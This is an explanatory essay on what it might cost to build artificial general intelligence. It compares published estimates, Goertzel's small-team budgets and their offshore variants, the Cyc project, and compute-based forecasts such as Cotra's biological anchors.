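# What it would cost to build artificial general intelligence, and how far offshore labour could lower the bill

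## What is being priced: the target, the kinds of cost and the range of figures

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess or only read medical scans. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* There is no agreed price for building AGI, and published figures range from about $10 million to $7 trillion.

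The low end of the range comes from Goertzel, who estimated in 2010 that a five-year project would cost $25 million in the United States, or $10 million to $13 million in a cheaper country. In *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal*, Goertzel (2013) asked for $80 million over eight years. The US Justice Department has since released the document.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started with a similar order of magnitude in mind. Its founders planned in late 2015 to raise $100 million. By early 2017 they had begun to calculate how much computing AGI might need, and concluded that it would take "billions of dollars per year". OpenAI (2024) gave this account in March 2024, during a legal dispute with Elon Musk, one of the founders. In a timeline that December, OpenAI (2024) attributed the billions to computing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has since spoken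 of far larger sums. He told Stanford students that he did not care whether the company burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*. He was expressing a willingness to spend, with no calculation behind the figures. Three months earlier, *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) had relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Altman wanted up to $7 trillion for AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion* described the plan as a network of chip factories. Windows Central noted that an OpenAI spokesman denied the firm was exploring projects of that size.

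The remaining figures concern the computing itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated the cost of ever larger computer clusters in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) asked what the US government could buy if it spent the same fraction of national income on AI as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gave his figure in a podcast interview, which NDTV summarised in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Sounds Alarm On AI Costs*. Windows Central quoted him mentioning the prices paid for individual researchers as a further expense.

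| Who | Year | Amount | What it buys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | 2010 | $25 million over 5 years; $10–13 million abroad | A team of 33 and a toddler-level system | Teaching the system to adult level |
| Goertzel | 2013 | $80 million over 8 years | A team of 80; child level, then adult level | Computing on today's scale |
| OpenAI | 2017 | Billions a year | Mainly computing | The number of years |
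| Altman, via Daniel | 2024 | Up to $7 trillion | Chip factories for OpenAI and others | The AI system itself |
| Altman, via Hetzner | 2024 | Up to $50 billion a year | Whatever OpenAI needs on the way to AGI | An end date |
| Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness | 2024 | $100 billion or less | One computer cluster, "pretty likely" enough for AGI | Researchers and data |
| Berg and Ho | 2025 | $122–244 billion a year | A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's | Any claim that the run produces AGI |
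| Suleyman, via NDTV | 2025 | Hundreds of billions over 5–10 years | A place among the leading developers | Any claim that this reaches AGI |

Almost all of this spread arises because the figures cover different things. Goertzel's figure would pay a few dozen programmers, while the $7 trillion would pay for factories that supply chips to many companies.

### The target

An estimate has to begin with the target, because the target determines when the spending stops. IBM acknowledges that AI researchers have not agreed on one, and the bar tends to rise as systems improve. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which passed the Turing test in 2025 by passing for human in conversation, and made almost no news. Musk, by contrast, argued in his suit against OpenAI that the company had already reached AGI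 with GPT-4, its 2023 model. If he were right, AGI would already have been built, using computers that cost roughly $500 million by Aschenbrenner's estimate, and most of the larger figures in the table would be prices for something other than AGI.

Goertzel's 2013 plan was to build a system with a young child's common sense and then teach it. By the end of the fifth year, the system was to pass a five-year-old's version of a machine intelligence test inside a video-game world, and a three-year-old's version in a robot body. Three years of teaching would follow. The plan is cheap because Goertzel expected the first phase to solve the hardest design problems, making the step from child to adult the smaller one. If he was wrong, the estimate needs an unknown additional sum for that second step.

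A second definition is economic: AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks "at human cost or less". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) takes this definition from an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The paper distinguishes such AI from a superhuman system that is expensive to run and from a cheap one with uneven abilities. A system that could do an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's pay would not meet the definition, so the cost of running the system is part of the target.

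The third kind of definition compares the system with capable adults, ability by ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, gives each a weight of 10%, and tests AI systems with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Long-term memory was the largest gap. The scores don't measure cost, so they can't be used to tell whether the missing 43 points would cost more or less than the first 57.

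Matching experts at their own work is an even stricter standard, and the best systems of late 2026 fall short of it. Frontier models can answer PhD-level science questions, build websites in seconds and interpret speech in real time. But when Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from the group's own work in November 2026, none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six, among them OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, included the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

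Whether a project counts as finished can depend on the definition chosen. If Goertzel's 2013 plan had gone exactly to schedule, he would have had his artificial child after five years and about $50 million. He would have finished by the first definition, though the system could have held hardly any paid job. After eight years and $80 million, it was to get a strong score on an adult intelligence test, prove theorems in undergraduate mathematics and plan genomics research at the level of a graduate student. It would still have been unfinished by the standard of working mathematicians and biologists, and the budget contained no money for the remaining work.

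### The kinds of cost and the basic sum

Once the target is fixed, the costs fall into four kinds. Staff cost means the loaded cost of each employee: salary, benefits, shares and the overheads that come with the person. Computing covers chips, rented or owned, and the buildings and electricity they need. Data covers the material from which a model learns, including data annotation, the paid human work of writing, labelling or grading examples. Everything else is offices, lawyers, travel and administration. The basic sum is then:

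Total cost = years × (staff + computing + data + everything else), with each item in dollars per year.

Spending nearly always changes from year to year, so the total usually has to be found by adding up each year's bill. The formula still shows how much the total depends on the number of years, which multiplies every other entry and is the one people know least about. Altman would not predict the number of years, even while promising to pay whatever AGI cost.

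Goertzel's 2013 inputs give a yearly bill of about $11 million, including $8 million for 80 people at $100,000 each and about $300,000 for rented servers. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer that trains large models, spends a much larger share on computing. It spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $192 million on computing and $72 million on staff, according to a breakdown that Epoch AI compiled from the company's stock-market filing. The breakdown has no separate line for data, so the other items include any payments for it. Halving every employee's pay would have cut Goertzel's bill by 36% and Z.ai's by 12%. Cheaper labour lowers the cost of staff and data annotation, but not the price of chips.

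### Amounts that look alike

"The cost of building" an AI system can refer to several quantities, which can differ by a factor of ten or more.

The cost most often quoted is that of the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, the company also pays for the computing used to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (training examples that a model writes) and train models it never releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, about a tenth of it on final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, with final runs at 12.3% of research computing for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Three companies are a small sample and each ratio has wide error bars, but the figures suggest that computing for the whole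 research programme costs roughly four to ten times as much as the final run, excluding staff.

Annual expenses and capital expenditure are also easy to confuse. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the owner spreads the $38 billion evenly over five years, it adds $7.6 billion to each year's bill. GPT-4's training cost is often given as $100 million, roughly the price of renting the chips for three months. Aschenbrenner objects in *Situational Awareness* that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that the developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs. He prefers the $500 million that the cluster cost. Both figures are defensible, but adding them together would count the same chips twice. OpenAI owned hardly any computers in 2024, and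 Epoch AI counts its $5 billion as rent for cloud computing, mostly in data centres that belonged to Microsoft. Adding Microsoft's spending on those data centres to OpenAI's rent would also be double counting.

Spending across the whole industry is also a poor guide to what any one attempt at AGI costs. Capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, but Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to the companies developing the most advanced models.

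A company's spending commitments can far exceed what it currently spends. In late 2026 Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, plus an expected $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, against revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). At that rate, it would take more than twenty years to spend the $895.4 billion. Some commitments are much closer to actual spending. OpenAI's promise to spend about $50 billion on computing, which Epoch AI puts at roughly triple the company's 2025 budget, covers 2026 alone.

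The cost also depends on whether a project aims to be first. A company at the frontier pays for the experiments that fail. One that follows can read the publications, study how the leading models behave, or train its own model on their outputs (distillation). Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should put a larger share of their research computing into final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. It is plausible that following saves money, but these ratios are weak evidence of how much. The low price of matching last year's best model is also a poor guide to the price of a system that nobody has built.

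Finally, a company pays once to develop a model and then pays for inference computing every time a customer uses it. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, on top of the $5 billion for research, and Anthropic spent an estimated $2.7 billion in 2025, against $4.1 billion for research. A budget for a child-level prototype can leave out inference for customers, but inference has to be counted under the definition that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, which requires AGI to work as cheaply as a person.

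## Pricing a small team that already has a design

The lowest estimates of AGI's cost assume that somebody already knows how to build it. The main remaining cost is paying programmers to turn the design into working software. Goertzel's 2010 budget is one such estimate, and it is easy to check because he listed how many people he needed for each job.

Goertzel drew up his budget in October 2010, just after finishing a 900-page book on CogPrime, a design for a thinking machine that he had been refining since about 1996. Programmers at his company, Novamente, and a few students and outside developers were turning the design into software through an open-source project called OpenCog. Goertzel estimated that about 40% of the design existed as code, but commercial contracts had largely determined which parts were written, and he did not expect the partial system to have 40% of the full design's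 abilities. AGI enthusiasts often asked him whether fast progress would take a Manhattan Project. He budgeted for the smallest team he thought could make reasonably fast progress.

### The budget line by line

| Role | People | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI programmers | 10 | $1.3 million |
| Programmers making OpenCog run efficiently on many machines | 5 | $650,000 |
| Robotics team | 5 | $650,000 |
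| Virtual-world team | 5 | $650,000 |
| System administrator, two testers, project manager, documentation manager | 5 | $650,000 |
| Goertzel, his longtime colleague Cassio Pennachin, business manager | 3 | $390,000 |
| All staff | 33 | $4.29 million |
| Computers and office | – | about $700,000 |
| Total | 33 | $5 million |

Goertzel assumed an average cost of $130,000 a year per person, including overheads. He wanted to pay close to market rates because he needed experienced people, many of whom had families and homes to support. He also assumed the team would work in a city with cheaper housing than Silicon Valley. Thirty-three people at that rate cost $4.29 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover computers and an office. The total over five years is $25 million.

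Staff account for 86% of the bill, but only ten of the 33 would work full-time on the AI itself. Their pay comes to $6.5 million over the five years, about a quarter of the total. Much of the rest would go to the robots, the virtual world and the software infrastructure that the AI would need to function.

The $25 million would pay only for the childlike system, which Goertzel called an "AGI toddler". One of his examples was a system that could respond sensibly when asked to build something surprising out of blocks. He hoped that getting from there to a scientist's abilities would not take much longer.

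The five years were a guess even for the toddler. Goertzel thought the work might take three years, or seven to eight. At $5 million a year, the same team at the same pay would cost $15 million to $40 million over that range.

### Moving the team abroad

Goertzel also gave totals for other locations. The last column of the table shows the average cost per employee that each total implies if computers and office space still cost $700,000 a year.

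| Location | Total over 5 years | Per year | Implied cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley | $35 million | $7 million | $191,000 |
| Another American city | $25 million | $5 million | $130,000 |
| A cheaper country, such as Brazil or China | $13 million | $2.6 million | $57,000 |
| The same, with more local staff | $10 million | $2 million | $39,000 |

Moving to Brazil or China would only halve the cost because many of the staff would be relocating from rich countries. They would still have expenses at home and would want to fly back to see their families. Other staff would refuse to leave the United States, and Goertzel expected their loss to reduce productivity modestly. He could lower the total to $10 million by hiring more people locally for work such as systems programming and the virtual world.

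He could not replace the whole team in this way. To succeed quickly, he wanted at least about half of its 33 members, or about 17 people, to have already worked on OpenCog or Novamente's software, since newcomers would spend too much time learning the system. They did not all have to be American, as OpenCog already had people in Brazil and China, but few people anywhere had this experience. Replacing them with cheaper programmers would save money only if it caused little delay. Even at the lowest rate, an extra year would add $2 million, a fifth of the total.

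Goertzel later expected offshore labour to save more. In a 2013 proposal for an $80 million project, he suggested that moving some of the research abroad could cut the cost by a factor of three to four. That looks too optimistic, because about $3 million of the proposed yearly bill was for things other than staff. Even if everyone worked for nothing, the cost could not fall by a factor of four unless those other items also became cheaper.

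*AGI Toddler Project*, an undated draft by Goertzel and Yu from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, gives a still lower figure. It proposes to reach the level of a three- to four-year-old child by 2015 for $3 million in total. Over the planned four years, that is $750,000 a year, which would pay for fewer than 20 people even at $39,000 each. Lower wages alone therefore can't explain the difference from the 2010 budget, and the draft must also have assumed a smaller team. Goertzel's prices for much the same child-level system range from $3 million to $35 million.

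### What the price takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the design works. CogPrime has several kinds of memory, each with its own methods of learning. It handles facts with probabilistic logic, learns skills by evolving small programs, and replays events in an internal simulator. These methods share one store of knowledge. When one method makes slow progress on a problem, the system can convert some of the relevant knowledge into another form and apply a different method.

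Goertzel calls this "cognitive synergy", and he expected each part of CogPrime to be much less capable alone than in the complete system. This makes the design expensive to test, because if a half-built system performs poorly, the cause could be a flawed design or the missing parts. Goertzel expected to show dramatic progress within three to five years, but by then a funder would have spent $15 million to $25 million.

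The evidence available in advance was a qualitative argument for the design, which Goertzel, Ke and colleagues gave in *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*. In 2010, Goertzel acknowledged that his book contained no watertight proof and that he might be wrong, but he believed the system should reach human level if its parts worked "vaguely as expected".

Goertzel also assumed that each unsolved problem was about the size of a doctoral thesis. He didn't count them, but the budget limits how many there could be. Ten AI programmers provide 50 person-years over five years. If each problem takes a researcher four or five years, the team has time for ten to twelve of them and none for ordinary programming. His 2013 proposal still described many of the algorithmic and implementation problems as open. By then he expected the child-level phase to cost about $9 million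 a year for five years, almost double the 2010 figure, though the newer plan also included work on genomics and mathematical proofs.

The third assumption was that the computers of 2010 were powerful enough. OpenCog's best machine had 16 processors and 96 gigabytes of memory. Goertzel thought an AI at the level of a human toddler would need a few hundred ordinary four-processor machines. For the research, he was 99% sure that a couple of hundred would be enough, and he thought a couple of dozen would probably do. If the finished toddler needed 5,000 machines, he expected a good demonstration to attract the money for them. The budget therefore left the risk of a large computing bill to later investors.

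All three assumptions affect the number of years. OpenCog's published roadmap once scheduled full human-level AGI for 2019 to 2021. Goertzel has written that he would consider the work about as worthwhile if his time estimate were wrong by a factor of five. That is a reasonable attitude for a researcher, but if the work took five times as long, a funder's bill under the 2010 budget would rise from $25 million to $125 million.

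### What happened after 2010

Goertzel did not get $25 million for a single five-year project. Much of the work went ahead in Hong Kong, where the government would pay 90% of a research grant if private donors paid the other 10%. In an interim report to one of those donors, OpenCog (2011) described the goal as a working prototype of simple AGI in a video-game world. A later grant, for toy robots that could learn and communicate, paid for six programmers in 2013 and 2014, according to LittleSis' *Funded by Ben Goertzel*. Goertzel expected to have ten the following year, still less than a third of the team he had budgeted for.

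The amounts were also small. Mycroft reported in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong* that the work received at least HK$8.9 million (about US$1.1 million) from the government. The financier Jeffrey Epstein committed at least US$113,000 of the private money between 2010 and 2015. Mycroft found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes. The government grants were less than 5% of the American budget and about 11% of the cheapest foreign one, so the Hong Kong project's failure to produce an AGI toddler is weak evidence of what the full team could have done.

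Goertzel's funding from all sources is harder to dismiss. In The Beachcomber's *After Epstein* (2026), he put the total for his AI projects over 17 years at "many tens of millions of dollars, maybe up to $50 million". The upper figure averages $2.9 million a year, more than the $2 million to $2.6 million he had wanted for a team abroad. The comparison is inexact because the 17 years probably began around 2001, when Epstein first gave him money, and the total covers many different projects. One team working on one system for five years might have achieved more with less. But a shortage of money can't be the whole explanation if he received about twice the price of the toddler.

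Ethiopia was the main test of cheaper labour. Goertzel and the entrepreneur Getnet Aseffa founded iCog Labs there in 2013, with seed money from an American investor who liked the idea of low-cost AI outsourcing. The company was to divide its time between OpenCog research and commercial work for foreign clients. It grew to 154 employees before the COVID-19 pandemic. Addis Fortune reported that by January 2026 it had 55 employees and half as many freelancers as before. iCog Labs advertises more than 200 experts in Dubai and Addis Ababa, who may not all be employees.

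Skilled Ethiopian programmers have also become more expensive, because they can now work directly for foreign companies. Addis Fortune gave the freelance rate as $25 an hour, or $50,000 for a full year of about 2,000 hours, well above the $39,000 per person in Goertzel's cheapest version. Few freelancers are likely to bill that many hours, and employees may earn much less. Still, a project that relies on cheap specialists can lose its cost advantage once other employers find them. iCog is now looking for customers within Ethiopia and wants to develop its own product.

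Goertzel's largest source of funds since 2017 has probably been SingularityNET, a company that is building a decentralised network for AI services. It sold a digital token to the public and kept a reserve of tokens to pay developers. The token later merged with others into one called ASI, which had a total market value of $541 million when Goertzel discussed it on Shapira's podcast in 2026 (*Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*). Most of that value belongs to token holders, so it is a poor measure of the research budget.

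In July 2024 SingularityNET announced that it would invest $53 million in AGI development, half of it in a modular supercomputer and data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Blockchain based AI startup to invest in data center modules from Ecoblox*. The supercomputer was meant partly for training neural networks and large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. That half, about $26 million, exceeded the entire 2010 budget, which had allowed at most $3.5 million for computers and offices together.

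SingularityNET has also paid for outside research. IT Brief UK reported on a $1.25 million grant programme covering 14 research areas related to OpenCog Hyperon, the successor to the original OpenCog software. The average is about $90,000 per area, less than the 2010 budget allowed for one employee for one year. One British researcher received $80,000 to work on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

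By 2026 Goertzel's team had spent three years on Hyperon's infrastructure, which he told Shapira "now basically works". The team was rebuilding a couple of decades' worth of AGI prototypes on it. Goertzel said the work needed "a lot more compute" and more people, and he was starting another organisation, OpenBGI, partly to provide them. He expected human-level AGI in 2029, give or take a few years.

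The most promising result so far, in Goertzel's view, is an AI agent called OmegaClaw. It uses a language model to decide what to do and records its actions, reasons and conversations in Hyperon's knowledge store. It can look these up later, which gives it a longer memory than the model has by itself. Goertzel said it was the first system in his career to turn out much more capable than he expected. He also acknowledged that it was "piggybacking" on language models. Other companies paid to develop those models, so OmegaClaw's development budget would leave out most of the cost of what makes it work.

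It also departs from his earlier plan. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, Goertzel argued that deep neural networks were the wrong foundation for human-level AGI but could serve as one part of it. He still gives them a supporting role, but the 2010 budget had no money for training large neural networks. A similar budget today would have to include money for access to them.

### Cyc and other small projects

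Cyc is an older and larger test of whether a team can build general intelligence from a design. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people write everyday knowledge as logical rules. Writers usually quote his early forecast as 350 person-years. Later accounts put the total at about 2,000 person-years and $200 million over four decades, and Cyc never reached general intelligence.

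Those totals imply an average of $100,000 per person-year, close to the rates that Goertzel used in 2010 and 2013. Lenat underestimated the amount of work by a factor of nearly six. Goertzel's team would have supplied 165 person-years, less than half of Lenat's forecast and about a twelfth of what Cyc eventually used. An overrun proportionally as large as Cyc's would have raised Goertzel's $25 million budget to more than $140 million. CogPrime was supposed to learn most of its knowledge, whereas Cyc's staff wrote it by hand, but each budget depended on one designer's judgement of how much work was left.

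Investors have backed other small projects with sums like Goertzel's. *Project PrimeAGi*, a presentation he used to seek funding, listed $10 million for GoodAI from its founder, Marek Rosa, $40 million for the company Vicarious, and the $1 billion that donors had committed to OpenAI. These figures show how much people were willing to risk on a team, not how much they estimated it would cost to finish the work.

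John Carmack, a co-creator of the video game *Doom*, raised $20 million in 2022 for his AGI company, Keen Technologies. He has made a more direct case for a small team, arguing that the essential program for AGI will probably be tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write, and that only a handful of important ideas are missing. If he is right, a large staff is of little use until somebody has those ideas, and a small one may be enough afterwards.

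Peter Voss, the founder of the AI company Aigo, has suggested why such ideas might have gone unnoticed. He told Intel that the founders of AI research wanted to build machines that could think and learn as people do, and expected to succeed within a year or two. When this proved harder, researchers turned to individual problems such as chess, where the engineers supplied the programs' cleverness. If most researchers stopped looking for general methods, a small group might find one that larger groups had missed. But the founders were experts and their estimate was still wrong by decades, which is a reason to be cautious about budgets too.

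### What it costs to find the idea

The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is good evidence that an important idea can take little work to write down. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in a 2017 paper, and a competent programmer can write a basic version in a few hundred lines. An estimate like Goertzel's could be correct if AGI needs one more idea of this kind and the team already has it.

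A finished system may need far more code than the central idea does. Goertzel himself pointed out to Shapira that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had about 600,000 lines of software on top of the language model. Carmack was talking about the essential program rather than a commercial product, so this doesn't refute him, but somebody has to write the rest of the code before the system can do a job.

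The larger problem is that a small-team budget prices one attempt. It leaves out the cost of all the other attempts by people who were just as confident and turned out to be wrong. If every project costs the same and has the same independent chance of success, the average amount spent to get one success is:

Expected cost = cost of one project ÷ chance that it succeeds.

At $10 million per project, a 10% chance of success gives an expected cost of $100 million, and a 1% chance gives $1 billion. Goertzel's $25 million budget is a good estimate of the cost of AGI only if his design was almost certain to work. An investor who gave it a 1% chance would have had to value success at more than $2.5 billion to justify funding it. Many investors might accept that bet, given what AGI could be worth.

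Goertzel suggested something similar on The Jim Rutt Show, where he imagined funding many different AGI projects at $10 million each over about five years. A hundred of them would cost $1 billion. He thought much larger sums could speed up the field, but he doubted that there were yet 10,000 credible projects to support. He still considered his own approach the most likely to succeed first.

Even the formula may underestimate the cost, because it assumes that a failed project ends on time. Cyc continued for decades, and Goertzel was still developing the successor to his 2010 system sixteen years later. Supporters can reasonably say that neither project had enough money or computing power. As long as that explanation remains plausible, funders can't be sure when to stop, and they keep paying for designs that may never work.

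Computing power makes the search more expensive too. In 2010 Goertzel thought a few dozen machines would probably be enough for all his team's research. In 2026 he told Shapira that better learning algorithms were necessary, and that researchers probably needed many machines even to run the experiments that would lead to them.

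## Pricing the computing power

Goertzel's 2010 budget set aside at most 14% for computers, but a company that trains large neural networks usually spends more on computing than on anything else. The cost of AGI built this way would therefore depend mainly on the cost of computing. Estimating that requires the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the training would take and the cost of each one. The cost per operation is fairly easy to work out, but nobody knows how many operations AGI would need.

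### From operations to dollars

In their study of research computing, Denain and Wu converted operations into dollars with this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Chip speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second at its peak. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chip reaches in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the part in brackets is the useful work one chip does in an hour.

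The H800, a chip that the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 35% utilisation, it performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁷ operations (FLOP) would take 800 million chip-hours, or about 370,000 chips running for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $1.6 billion.

The cost rises in proportion to the number of FLOP. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost $1.6 trillion, and one of 10³⁴ FLOP would cost $16 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the world economy produces in a year.

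The next table changes one input at a time, mostly within the ranges that Denain and Wu considered plausible.

| Input changed | New value | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1.6 billion |
| Price of a chip-hour | $1.50 | $1.2 billion |
| Price of a chip-hour | $3 | $2.4 billion |
| Chip speed, using less precise arithmetic | 1.513 × 10¹⁵ per second | $1.0 billion |
| Utilisation | 15% | $3.7 billion |
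| Utilisation | 5% | $11 billion |
| FLOP required | 10³⁰ | $1.6 trillion |
| FLOP required | 10³⁴ | $16 quadrillion |

The 5% figure applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating the attempts uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. For ordinary training, the plausible prices and utilisation rates give a cost of $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion. The FLOP requirement affects the cost far more, since raising it from 10²⁷ to 10³⁴ multiplies the cost by ten million.

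A real training run provides a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has the same peak speed as the H800. Renting the chips at about $2 an hour would have cost $490 million. A second calculation, based on electricity and the value the chips lost during the run, also came to $490 million.

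Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for which the formula gives a cost of $800 million at 35% utilisation. The figures would match if xAI had achieved 57% utilisation, or had used less precise arithmetic for part of the run. The estimates could also be off, because they rely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Still, an error of about 60% is tolerable in this kind of estimate.

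### How much computation would AGI need?

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and xAI's Grok-3 was the first recorded above 10²⁶, in February 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be only twice the size of Grok 4's. Anyone who prices AGI's final training run at $1.6 billion is therefore predicting that twice Grok 4's training compute would be enough.

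One way to estimate the computing power required is to extrapolate from existing models. Language models predict text more accurately when developers train them with more computation, and the improvement is regular enough to project forward. As the predictions improve, a judge needs to read more of a model's writing to tell it from a person's. Epoch AI used this relationship to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model whose scientific papers were indistinguishable from human-written ones.

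The calculation depends on how long such a paper is and how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. Epoch set both values by internal poll, which put the length at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the human judge's requirement at about 53 times as much text, with a plausible range of 10 to 290. Even with better inputs, the method could mislead, because a model might learn to write a convincing paper without being able to do the research it describes.

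### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in a 2020 draft report, using the human brain and its evolution as reference points. She wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky defined this on his blog, Cold Takes, as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He had in mind systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

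Cotra began with several guesses, or anchors, for the computation such a system would need.

Cotra's smallest estimate started from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this figure because she expected a machine to learn less efficiently than a child. Developers have since trained dozens of models with more than ten times the unadjusted figure, so that amount was clearly not enough with the methods they used.

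For the middle anchors, Cotra assumed a neural network that did about as much computation per second as a brain, and estimated how much computation it would take to train. The estimate depended on how long the network had to act before its performance could be judged. A next-word prediction can be scored immediately, while the results of running a company may take years to appear. If every training example lasts a thousand times longer, training takes about a thousand times more computation. Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long tasks, ranging from seconds to years. For another anchor, Cotra based the size of the network on the amount of information in the human genome.

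The largest anchor was the computation performed by every nervous system in evolutionary history. Tiny worms called nematodes are so numerous that Cotra could ignore all other animals. She put the total at around 10⁴¹ FLOP, though *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on the forecast, gives 10⁴⁵.

Cotra spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. Astral Codex Ten describes the gap between GPT-3 and AGI in her model as twelve orders of magnitude, which implies that AGI would require about 10³⁵ FLOP. At the prices used above, that much computation would cost $160 quadrillion.

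No one could pay that, so Cotra estimated when it would become affordable. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year. She assumed that developers would spend $1 billion on the largest training run by 2025, doubling every two years until it reached about 1% of US national output. Transformative AI would become possible once developers could afford a training run with the required computation, and her central forecast for this was the early 2050s.

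It is easier to get a date from this method than a price, because Cotra's model assumes that the final training run will cost whatever developers are willing to pay in the year it becomes possible. The model caps that spending at 1% of US output, currently about $300 billion.

#### The objections

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because he saw no reason to trust the anchors and expected researchers to discover a new kind of AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. An engineer in 1900 could not have built an aeroplane by spending more on the methods of the time, but two decades later engineers had solved the problem. If Yudkowsky is right, the cost of computing under present methods is a poor guide to what AGI will cost.

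The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the complexity of Cotra's model obscured its dependence on one or two assumptions, especially that chips would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the forecast was overconfident because Cotra had used single values for important trends that were uncertain.

Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, but in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the biological anchors method as a useful way to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Those limits are too far apart to help much with a budget, because the largest anchor is at least 10¹⁷ times the smallest.

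#### What has happened since

In 2022, Cotra moved her own central estimate to 2040. The following year, the researcher Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which brought the model's estimate forward from 2053 to 2043.

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts both underestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 John Crox compared their assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two had been close on spending and chip prices, but that algorithms had improved threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold they assumed. Counting those improvements, the computation available for the largest training runs had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected.

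At a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years, compared with about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers had cut the computation needed to match a well-known program called AlexNet by a factor of 44, halving it about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not test their improvements directly on a system that did not yet exist. Progress on the most advanced models turned out to be faster than on AlexNet's task, where researchers may already have found the easiest savings.

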